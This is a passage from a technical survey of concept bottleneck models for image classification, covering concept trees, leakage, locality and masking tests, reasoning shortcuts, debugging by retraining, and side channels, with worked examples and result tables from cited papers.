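Suppose a photograph has a probability of 0.9 of showing an animal. If it does, the animal has a probability of 0.8 of being domesticated, and if it is domesticated, a probability of 0.7 of being a cat. The probability that the photograph shows a domesticated cat is the product of the three, about 0.50.

A flat CBM in their comparison classified a cat partly by "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The tree assigns these concepts to the vehicle branch, where they cannot help distinguish a cat from a dog.

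The next table compares trees with four branching points to a flat CBM called LaBo, which draws on the same candidate concepts. On each dataset, both use the same total number of concepts, from 60 on CIFAR-10 to 400 on the bird dataset and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Flat, named concepts | Tree, named concepts | Flat, random concepts | Tree, random concepts | NEC, flat and tree |
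|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 76.5 | 58 and 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 184 and 55 |
| UCF101 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 191 and 46 |
| CUB | 65.1 | 65.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 358 and 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 369 and 92 |

The trees are as accurate as the flat models when the concepts are named, and they use far fewer concepts per label. They are less accurate with random concepts, as the theory of separate concept sets predicts, but this difference almost disappeared when Wang and Paschke gave each of the four branching points as many random concepts as the whole flat model had.

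The tree protects strongly against random concepts only on CIFAR-10. On the other four datasets, it lowers the accuracy of random concepts by four to seven points, and on TinyImageNet their accuracy is still within six points of that of the named ones. The flat models in the table also have no sparsity penalty. A flat head penalized to the same NEC as the tree would be a fairer comparison, and it might resist random concepts about as well.

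A deeper tree isolates the concepts more, but it divides the same total among more branching points, and accuracy falls. The tree also does not make the concept values correct. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, the model activated "orange streaks", which the bird did not have.

For annotated concepts, the oracle test has to run separately at each branching point, using the true values of that point's concepts and only the examples that belong below it. A concept set can be complete for the whole task while one branching point lacks a concept it needs because the procedure assigned that concept elsewhere. In joint training, the label loss would then push the concepts at that point to encode the missing information, and an oracle test on all the concepts at once would not reveal the gap.

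## Checking that concepts rest on the right evidence

A classification head that uses only a few relevant concepts can still mislead readers. The encoder may predict "leg colour" from the bird's head, or the units named "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space" may each represent the other's concept. Changing the image reveals when the encoder relies on the wrong evidence. Swapped concepts need a different check because they depend on the annotations and on which combinations of concepts occur in the training data.

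Leakage scores such as CTL and ICL do not detect whether an encoder predicts concepts from the wrong evidence. An encoder that recognises a bird's species and outputs the concept values annotated for that species scores zero on both, whichever pixels it uses.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output. The simplest method takes the gradient of a concept value with respect to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages these gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

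Margeloiu and colleagues used both methods and Integrated Gradients to draw such maps for the bird models, on photographs where the models predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the legs. Both the jointly trained and the independently trained model showed these problems, so joint training cannot be the only cause.

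Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Their evidence is also a few pictures that readers have to judge by eye. A more direct test is to change the image and measure the effect on the concept value.

### Changing pixels outside the concept's region

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines it. An encoder respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect the concept's predicted value. Their adversarial test searches for the changes outside the region that alter this prediction most. The masking test blacks out either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept. The comparison test looks for real images that have the same annotation for a concept but differ most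 in its predicted value.

The first experiments used images with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes are independent, so one position gives no information about another. All the encoders learned the concepts perfectly, but the adversarial search still changed the concept values by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for encoders with seven layers. Depth mattered even when the number of parameters or the receptive field (the part of the image that can affect a unit) stayed the same. Weight decay and adversarial training could not bring the change below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

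The adversarial search can produce pixel patterns that no camera would record, so masking better shows how a model behaves in ordinary use. The table gives the average change in a concept's value, first for masking the concept's own region and then for masking an unrelated one. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls. A ProbCBM represents each concept as a normally distributed vector.

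| Model | Shapes | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | not tested | 0.053 / 0.052 | not tested |
| CEM | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

The ordinary CBM does well on the shapes. If the two shapes are equally common and an encoder gives the same answer for every blank position, its value changes by 0.5 on average, which matches the result. On the birds, masking the tail changes the value for "tail colour" barely more than masking another part does. Raman and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers the tail's colour from the body or head.

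They also see CEMs and ProbCBMs as promising because the adversarial search changed these models' values less, but the masking results don't support this. On the shapes, covering an unrelated object changed a CEM's values almost as much as covering the right one. On the birds, its values barely changed in either case, so small changes don't show that a model uses the right evidence. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, likewise found that a CEM's concept values hardly changed when they covered the relevant part of the bird.

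*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a similar test that deletes a concept's region and divides the new concept score by the old one. A ratio near 1 means the score did not depend on the region. For label-free CBMs, Saralajew and colleagues cite earlier results of 87% to 90%.

### How per-class annotation rewards the wrong evidence

Concept values in the bird data are assigned per class, so they apply even to photographs that do not show the relevant part. Suppose half of the species have yellow legs, and the legs are out of view in 40% of the photographs. When the legs are hidden, an encoder that uses only the legs can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. This adds 0.28 nats to the average concept loss. An encoder that recognises the species from the head avoids this extra loss and can ignore the legs even when they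 are visible.

The concept loss itself therefore favours the wrong evidence. Raising λ strengthens that preference, and separate training does not remove it.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the per-class values with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs, or about 84% when counting only the annotators' most confident judgements. The encoders of Koh and colleagues agreed with the per-class values on about 97% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder can exceed 82% by a wide margin only by using cues to the species. That is probably too strong, because a single crowdworker annotated each photograph, and majority voting removes some of the crowdworkers' mistakes. But when the legs are hidden, the photograph still provides no direct evidence for concepts about them.

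They also replaced the usual image network with one in which each feature depends on a small patch of the photograph. A classifier trained on the resulting concept values identified the species 43% of the time, versus 72% for an ordinary network. Joint training raised species accuracy again and lowered concept accuracy. Small patches did not guarantee the right evidence either, since with per-class annotations the encoder used patches on the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

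Per-image annotation removes the reward for guessing hidden parts, but it also makes the concept set less complete. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the true per-image values identified only 37.5% of the birds. Under joint training, leakage would then reduce the label loss by more. A developer who switches to per-image annotation therefore needs to repeat the oracle comparison and may need a larger λ.

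### When per-image annotation works

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested per-image annotation on synthetic pictures of three playing cards. Each of the 52 cards was a concept, and the label was the type of poker hand. They measured how much of the positive relevance for a concept fell on the correct card, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network one layer at a time.

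For most concepts, the share was between 70% and 80%. For a network trained without a concept loss, it was 30% to 40%, close to the one-third that would result from an even spread over three cards.

In another version, every hand type always had the same three cards. The two and four of hearts then appeared only together, so an encoder could predict either card by detecting the other. For most concepts, little of the relevance fell on the right card. The four of clubs, which appeared in two hand types with different other cards, was an exception. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with per-image annotation, so it did not reveal the problem.

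Furby and colleagues also used CheXpert, a set of chest x-rays with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "pacemaker or other support device". Training with per-image annotations produced saliency maps that differed between concepts and often fell within areas that radiologists had outlined. When all the training images with a given number of findings shared the same concept values, the maps highlighted similar areas for every concept. But with per-image annotations, no concept had more than about 40% of its relevance inside the outlined area, and "lung opacity" did better with the shared values.

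Experiments on playing cards and x-rays suggest that an encoder needs accurate annotations and a wide variety of concept combinations. The evidence from the playing cards is clearer, because the x-ray training annotations were extracted automatically from radiology reports. The quantitative comparisons also used separately trained models, so they do not measure what joint training adds.

### How correlated concepts allow substitution

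Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well an encoder can predict a concept without using that concept's own evidence. Suppose it already knows some other concepts perfectly, and s of their values are useful cues. Each cue occurs in at least a fraction β of the images and predicts the target concept with an error of at most α. Then some predictor based only on the other concepts has an error ε of

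$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With ten cues that each occur in 30% of images and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, where the second term is the chance that no cue occurs. The encoder could therefore be about 92% accurate on "tail colour" without using the tail. This calculation assumes that the cues occur independently. If all ten always occurred together, the chance that no cue occurs would be 70%.

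More varied training data make substitution harder. In Raman and colleagues' comparison test, the differences between images with the same annotation shrank as they added concept combinations to the training set. With half of the available ones, the difference was 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on both the birds and COCO. Adding combinations also added training images, which may account for some of the improvement.

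Another good test is to show the model a new combination of attributes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses 38,400 generated pictures of familiar bird species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. For that picture, a CBM still predicted a blue crown, along with all the other attributes annotated for blue jays. Models trained on per-image annotations also failed to detect the changed attributes reliably. Bader and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few combinations of attributes. The use of synthetic pictures could also contribute to the failures, although the researchers used an automatic filter and human checks to remove pictures that did not show the intended change.

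### The changed-background test

Concepts can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path. For testing, they reassigned the backgrounds, so a species might appear in a coffee shop instead.

The standard network's label error was 0.627, compared with 0.482 for both the joint and the independent CBM and 0.496 for the sequential CBM. On the original photographs, the standard network had been the most accurate of the four.

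Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept. If 50 species have black wings, "black wing" appears against 50 types of background in training, so no single background predicts it well. But each species has only one background, so the background can predict the label.

The protection is only partial. An encoder could still use the background to predict the species, then output all 112 concept values for that species. The CBMs had a concept error of about 0.07, roughly twice their error on the original photographs, and they misidentified almost half of the birds. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the test images differ from the training images. If a hospital prints a marker on most x-rays with bone spurs, the marker predicts the concept too, and a concept layer offers little protection.

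### Concepts that exchange meanings

Suppose the severity score of a knee is 2 × spur + 1 × narrowing. An encoder swaps the two concepts, so that its "spur" unit detects narrowing and its "narrowing" unit detects spurs. The head can swap them back:

$$s=1\cdot\hat c_{\text{spur}}+2\cdot\hat c_{\text{narrowing}}=1\cdot c_{\text{narrowing}}+2\cdot c_{\text{spur}}$$

Every score is correct, but the weights make narrowing look twice as important as a spur. For a knee with a spur and no narrowing, the units show 0 for "spur" and 1 for "narrowing". If a radiologist corrects both values, the score falls from 2, which is correct, to 1.

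A reasoning shortcut is a solution that predicts the training labels correctly with the wrong concepts. Researchers first studied such shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, where the head, which maps concepts to labels, is often a fixed logical rule. With a fixed rule, a model can swap two concepts and still predict the right labels only if the rule treats both concepts alike. For example, a driving model can confuse "pedestrian" with "red light" because both mean that the car must stop. A learned head can adjust to any swap, so the labels can be correct even when the two concepts affect them differently.

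Bortolotti and colleagues do not count a pure swap as a shortcut if the head undoes it. They mainly study unnamed units, which people later match to annotated examples, correcting the swap. In a CBM whose units are named from the start, the same swap misleads anyone who reads the weights.

Concept annotations normally prevent a swap, because swapping two concepts makes the concept loss very large. They work less well when the concepts are strongly correlated. If spurs and narrowing agree in 98% of the training x-rays, swapping them makes each concept wrong in only 2% of cases. Computing concept accuracy on only the images where the two concepts disagree can reveal a swap, because accuracy on those images would be close to zero.

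### When the data determine the concepts and the head

No renaming can repair some solutions. Suppose a label is 1 whenever at least one of two binary concepts is present. The encoder could put the label itself into one unit and a constant into the other, and the head could copy the first unit. This is another joint reasoning shortcut, and Bortolotti and colleagues count how many a task allows. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α the map from true to learned concepts, β the head and β* the true rule. The number of shortcuts is

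$$\#\{(\alpha,\beta):\ \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)\ \text{for every training } g\}\;-\;\#\{\text{intended pairs}\}$$

In the two-concept example, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps α and 2⁴ = 16 possible heads. If all four combinations occur in training, 216 of the 4,096 pairs predict every label correctly. Eight of these are intended pairs, which may swap the concepts or invert either of them as long as the head undoes the change, and the other 208 are shortcuts. Fixing the head to the true rule leaves 26 shortcuts. For the parity of the sum of two digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed head and about 100,000 with a learned one.

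They prove that a model that fits the training labels as well as possible has the intended concepts and head if four conditions hold:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The count of shortcuts is zero.
- When two sets of concept values lead to different labels, the head is never more confident about a blend of them than about the more confident of the two.

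An ordinary linear head can violate the last condition if there are three or more labels. Suppose one set of concept values gives the labels scores of 6, 5 and −6, and another gives −6, 5 and 6. The head's confidence is 0.73 in both cases. Halfway between the two sets of concept values, the scores are 0, 5 and 0, and the head predicts the middle label with a confidence of 0.99. An encoder could therefore use intermediate values to signal that label, and the proof would not apply.

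Full annotation greatly reduces the number of solutions. In the two-concept example, it fixes α and leaves only one head that fits all four combinations. If one combination is missing from the training data, the head can assign either label to it, so two solutions remain, one of them wrong.

### What the remedies achieved

Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on pairs of handwritten digits without concept annotations. When the label was the sum, a task that allows no shortcuts, the F₁ score for the concepts was 0.99. When the label was only the parity of the sum, the F₁ score was 0.09 for the concepts but still 0.90 for the labels.

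They then returned to the parity task whose training data contain no pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. The table gives F₁ scores for the label, with and without two kinds of supervision.

| Digits annotated | Head also trained on true digits | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

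Adding a loss that trains the head on the true concepts produced a rule that worked on the missing pairs, which annotations alone did not do. This loss requires no further data if the developer already has annotations. The result may not be dependable, however, because when Bortolotti and colleagues tested that head alone on the true digits of the missing pairs, its score was 0.69 and varied widely between runs.

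Other remedies helped little on the ordinary parity task. The researchers tried making the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, spreading predictions evenly over the possible concept values, and using contrastive learning, which keeps predictions stable when the image changes slightly. None improved the concepts or the head beyond what annotations achieved, though contrastive learning did stop the encoder from merging different digits into one value.

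A few annotated examples may be enough when the rule is known. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between concept assignments that explain the labels equally well. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that comparing inputs with prototypes, or typical examples, greatly reduces reasoning shortcuts. Both rely on a fixed rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that when the head is learned, both the concepts and the head need checking.

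### Removing a concept and retraining

If an expert finds that a bird classifier relies on a "beach" concept, deleting that concept from the head may not fix the problem. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, by Eric Enouen and Sainyam Galhotra, gives two reasons. The remaining concepts may still contain information about the beach, and the model may have relied on the beach so heavily that it predicts poorly without it. A workshop paper on the same method, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, describes an encoder with these problems as "incomplete or entangled".

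Ordinary retraining does not solve the problem, because the shortcut still predicts the labels in the training data. Enouen and Galhotra retrained one model after users had removed background concepts from it, and "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its most important concepts.

Their method, CBDebug, first uses the removed concepts' values to estimate how strongly each training image shows the unwanted evidence. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of evidence v and label y from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the image's weight in retraining is

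$$u=\frac{\eta(y,v)}{1-\eta(y,v)}$$

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. Waterbirds over water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53. Waterbirds over land make up only 2.5% of the real data but also 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concept into images with low weights, which weakens the association further.

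Six people chose which concepts to remove from two kinds of model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net discovers image patches that serve as concepts, while Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score named concepts. The table gives the percent accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy in the Waterbirds dataset.

| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 25.8 |
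| Removal only | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Removal and reweighting | 74.2 | 55.6 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but nearly halved Post-hoc CBM's accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM had few other concepts to use because it had only 10 to 30 in total, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200. CBDebug improved both models, but the Post-hoc CBM result had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. The repair can also lower average accuracy. On celebrity portraits, where a language model chose the concepts to remove, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

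These results do not directly cover a jointly trained CBM with annotated concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the head, so the gain came from choosing better concepts, not from disentangling the encoder. They retrained all of PIP-Net, so its 7.5-point gain is the closer comparison.

In an annotated CBM, the unwanted evidence often has no concept of its own. For example, someone has to record which knee x-rays contain a hospital's marker before the developer can reweight the data against it. Reweighting also fails if every severe knee in the data has the marker, because there are no images of severe knees without it to weight more heavily. The developer then has to collect such images or edit the marker out of existing ones.

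## When the concepts are not enough: side channels and tolerated leakage

Even when a model predicts its concepts from the right evidence, there may be too few of them to determine the label. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the photographs, while a model with a side channel identified 73.3%. A developer can accept the lower accuracy, annotate more concepts, add a side channel, or let the concept values leak extra information about the label.

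Annotating more concepts is the only option that raises accuracy and keeps the whole prediction readable, but annotations are expensive, and experts may not know which concepts are missing. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise flare-ups of a chronic lung disease partly from a "saber sheath trachea", a narrowed windpipe. Most clinicians asked to list the relevant signs would name overinflated lungs and miss the windpipe. A leaky model can help experts look for missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts consider revising the concept set if soft concept values predict the label better than hard ones.

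A completeness score measures how much is missing. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), define it as

$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;x,c)}$$

which is the share of the available label information that the true concepts supply. In the three-concept experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, two true concepts supply 0.5 bit about a label with an entropy of 1 bit, and the input supplies the rest, so C is 0.5. On the birds, C reached 1 while the accuracy of a head with true concept values was still rising as concepts were added. Havasi and colleagues explain that an annotation can contain information that the photograph lacks, such as the colour of a hidden belly. A score of 1 therefore means that a side channel has nothing to add, even though more annotations might still help.

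### Extra unannotated units

The simplest side channel is a few extra units in the concept layer that have no annotations and no concept loss. A model with such units is called a hybrid CBM. The extra units are meant to learn what the annotated concepts lack, so that the annotated units can encode only their own concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by adding one free unit to their model with a missing concept. Over repeated runs, the unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it does not consistently align with that concept. The unit probably still learned much of the concept in many runs, but with an arbitrary sign. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, the AUC was typically about 0.41 away from 0.5, since √(0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.41, so many runs must have had AUCs near 0.1 or 0.9. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9 because reversing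 the unit's sign turns one into the other, and nothing in training fixes that sign.

However, the annotated units stayed impure and still predicted other concepts with AUCs above 0.6. The free unit also sometimes contained information about the annotated concepts. The joint loss does not reward the encoder for moving extra information from the annotated units to the free one.

With many free units, the head may also stop using the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) describes two tests for this. One enters the true concept values and checks whether label accuracy improves. The other replaces the side channel's values with arbitrary ones. If the concepts are useful but incomplete, accuracy should drop in the second test but stay above chance. If it drops to chance, the head was relying only on the side channel. The paper also warns against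 forcing the side channel to be uncorrelated with concepts that predict the label poorly, because this restricts the side channel without making the concepts more useful.

### Hard concepts with a side channel

Havasi and colleagues combine a side channel with hard concept values, so that the extra information has only one way through. The side channel consists of binary values r, 20 for hospital records and 100 for the birds. Training maximises

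$$\sum_i\Big[\log p(c_i\mid x_i)+\log \mathbb E_{r\sim p(r\mid x_i)}\,p(y_i\mid c_i,r)\Big]$$

In the second term, the head receives the true concept values c_i together with side values computed from the input. The label loss therefore cannot directly distort the predicted concept values, although it can still affect layers that the concepts and the side channel share. Training the head on true concept values also prepares it for interventions, as in independent training.

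A user can switch the side channel off. A small network then estimates the probability of each set of side values from the concepts alone, and the model averages its predictions over those sets, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose 30% of knees with a bone spur have a side value of 1, and the head gives a 0.9 probability of severe disease when the side value is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0. With the channel off, every knee with a spur gets a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, which depends only on the spur.

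Their other change is an autoregressive encoder, which handles concepts that depend on each other. When an animal seems equally likely to have fur or scales, an ordinary encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Drawing the two concepts independently then produces an animal with both a quarter of the time and one with neither another quarter of the time. An autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts one after another, using the values it has already drawn, so it can learn that fur rules out scales. The table gives the percentage of examples with every concept correct, followed by label accuracy. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using concepts such as "severe fever".

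| Model | Hospital records | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 / 45.9 | 48.1 / 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 / 48.0 | 47.7 / 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 / 48.0 | 47.9 / 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 / 47.9 | 0.1 / 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 / 46.6 | 68.0 / 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 / 48.5 | 81.4 / 81.7 |

The hard autoregressive model matches or nearly matches the joint models on the label without passing on soft values. Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but leakage cannot fully explain it on the birds. The soft independent model and the hard model train their encoders on the same concept loss, yet the soft model gets every concept right on 48.1% of the photographs and the hard model on 68.0%. The hard model trained for 150 epochs and the soft models for 60, which probably accounts for much of the difference.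 The hard model's two bird scores are also almost equal, as one would expect if its encoder infers the concepts from the species.

Both concept sets in the table are complete, so these results do not test the side channel. To test it, Havasi and colleagues trained models on subsets of the concepts. The hard model matched the joint soft model's label accuracy when the side channel was on, and matched a hard model without a side channel when it was off. Interventions on the hospital records worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts, but interventions on the birds worked less well when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

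The method takes much longer to train. Based on the published times per epoch, the complete model took about 19 times as long as a soft CBM on the hospital records and five to six times as long on the bird data.

### How a side channel lets in shortcuts

A side channel has access to the whole image, including the scanner marks and backgrounds that a concept layer partly excludes. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a label y = c + u, where c is a known concept and u an unknown one. The image also contains a shortcut s that equals c throughout the training data. Every head of the form

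$$\hat y=(1-t)\,c+u+t\,s$$

then fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t. An L2 penalty selects t = 0.5, so half of the concept's contribution disappears once s no longer follows c. A head that uses only c avoids the shortcut but loses u.

Wang and colleagues call their remedy a concept-credible model and propose two versions. The residual version fits a concept-based model first and then trains the side channel on what that model fails to predict. In the example, the remainder is u, and s gets no weight as long as it is unrelated to u. The other version trains the head with the EYE penalty, short for "expert yielded estimates":

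$$J=\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1+\sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2+\lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

Here θ_c contains the weights on the known concepts and θ_x the weights on the side channel's features. J penalizes θ_x more heavily, so if a feature duplicates a concept, its weight shifts to the concept. In the example, J equals 1 + t + √(2 + 2t²) for t between 0 and 1. It increases with t, from 2.41 at t = 0 to 3.08 at t = 0.5, so minimizing it gives t = 0. The unknown concept u keeps its weight because no other input can replace it.

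In a test on the birds, they added noise to the photographs at a level that depended on the concepts, and therefore on the species. The clean test photographs had no added noise. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Test with the shortcut | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Concepts only | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Concepts and side channel, no penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Concepts and side channel, EYE penalty | 76.0 | 75.2 |
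| Concepts first, side channel on the remainder | 75.6 | 76.0 |

The unrestricted side channel raised accuracy by about four points when the shortcut still predicted the label, but on clean photographs it reduced accuracy compared with having no side channel. Both concept-credible models kept the gain.

The experiment favoured them because the noise level contained no label information beyond the concepts. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that nobody can check it without knowing the shortcut. Their rule for setting the penalty, which also depends on this assumption, is to choose the strongest penalty that leaves validation accuracy statistically no worse than a standard network's. If the validation data contain a shortcut that predicts the label better than the concepts do, this rule keeps the shortcut.

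They also predicted fluid in the lungs from chest x-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The EYE model outperformed the alternatives across the range of test conditions, but every model got worse when the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed. The "known concepts" were 2,048 unnamed features from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, so the experiment tested robustness but not whether the weights can be interpreted.

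Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested such penalties more widely. They used synthetic data with two known concepts, two unknown concepts and one shortcut. L1, L2 and EYE penalties all removed the shortcut when it was correlated only with the known concepts, but all three failed when it was correlated with the unknown concepts or was a noisy copy of the label.

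An L1 penalty can even favour the shortcut. If the label depends on u₁ + u₂ and the shortcut equals that sum in training, a weight of 1 on the shortcut incurs half the penalty of weights of 1 on both u₁ and u₂. A fourth method, which penalises each feature according to its estimated causal effect, succeeded in all three cases. But Hong and colleagues had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the method did not have to identify the shortcut.

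Results on real data also depended on what the shortcut was correlated with. The penalties worked on coloured handwritten digits, but on a sentence-pair task, penalties strong enough to reduce use of the shortcut also reduced predictive performance. When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network, the penalties failed even for a shortcut correlated only with known concepts.

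Regularising towards the known concepts therefore protects against shortcuts that duplicate those concepts, but not against shortcuts that stand in for a missing concept. The purpose of a side channel is to supply missing concepts, so someone still has to test the model on images where the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed.

### The case for removing leakage

Parisini and colleagues argue that developers should design models to prevent leakage, because leakage makes a model's reasoning "effectively obscure" to the people who oversee it. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept describes. Joint training can then encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade also changes that hidden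 information, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to tumour grade.

Removing the leakage would not correct the recommendations, because the model would still lack information about spread. But it would make this limitation visible, since two patients with the same biopsy concepts would get the same recommendation. A clinician who knows about the spread could then overrule it. The better remedy here is to add a concept for spread and an input, such as a body scan, from which the encoder can detect it.

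### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, removing all leakage costs so much accuracy that few people would use the model. He therefore separates harmful leakage from a benign kind. Suppose each concept's representation has two parts, one that an intervention replaces, written c̄_j, and a residual part r_j that it leaves alone. Let r be all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

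$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(y;r\mid c)\approx I(y;x\mid c)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(y;\bar c_j\mid r_j,\hat c_{-j})\approx I(y;c_j\mid c_{-j})$$

where the subscript −j means all concepts except j. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the label information that the true concepts lack. Localisation requires the replaceable part of each concept to contain what that concept contributes to the label, so that a correction has its proper effect.

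To encourage this, he adds a third loss to joint training, which is the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i,r(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

With cross-entropy and a sufficiently flexible head, the lowest achievable value of this loss per example is H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c). The term H(y | c) depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises I(y; r | c), which is the sufficiency condition.

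No such proof exists for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. If the true value of a concept always appears in the same unit, the encoder does not need to store that concept elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network without a concept loss, but entered true concept values into 22 of its units when computing L_int. After training, those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

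The definition excludes the leakage that misleads a reader of ordinary soft concept values. In a CBM with one number per concept, intervening on every concept overwrites the whole layer and leaves no residual. Leakage can satisfy the sufficiency condition only in parts of the model that interventions do not overwrite, such as extra units or the vectors of a concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as leakage, while Parisini and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the concept values contain, so they disagree partly about what to call a side channel.

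His main example is a hybrid CBM with 22 concept units and 500 free ones, trained with a weight of 5 on L_int. It was 26 points more accurate than the independently trained model, its concepts were almost as accurate (a mean AUC of 93.7% compared with 93.9%), and it responded well to interventions. Without L_int, large hybrid CBMs hardly responded to interventions.

He also compared the heads by listing, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independent one. On average, the lists shared 4.31 units, about the same as for two independent models trained from different random starts (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that a well-trained leaky model uses the concepts much as a leak-free one does.

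The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. As with logits, the encoder can scale up the free units' values so that small weights are enough, and the units then drop out of the list while contributing as much as before. Comparing each unit's weight multiplied by its standard deviation would be a fairer test. Small contributions also add up. If each of the 500 free units typically moves a species' score by 0.1, independently of the others, together they typically move it by 0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.2. The side channel must matter a great deal, since the model is 26 points more accurate with it.

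Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that incomplete concepts only partly explain any model, whether or not it leaks. That holds for the true label, but a model's prediction can still be fully explained. If a hard CBM without a side channel predicts the wrong species, its concept values and weights fully account for that prediction. In the hybrid model, they account for only part of the score.

### Harm from correcting only some concepts

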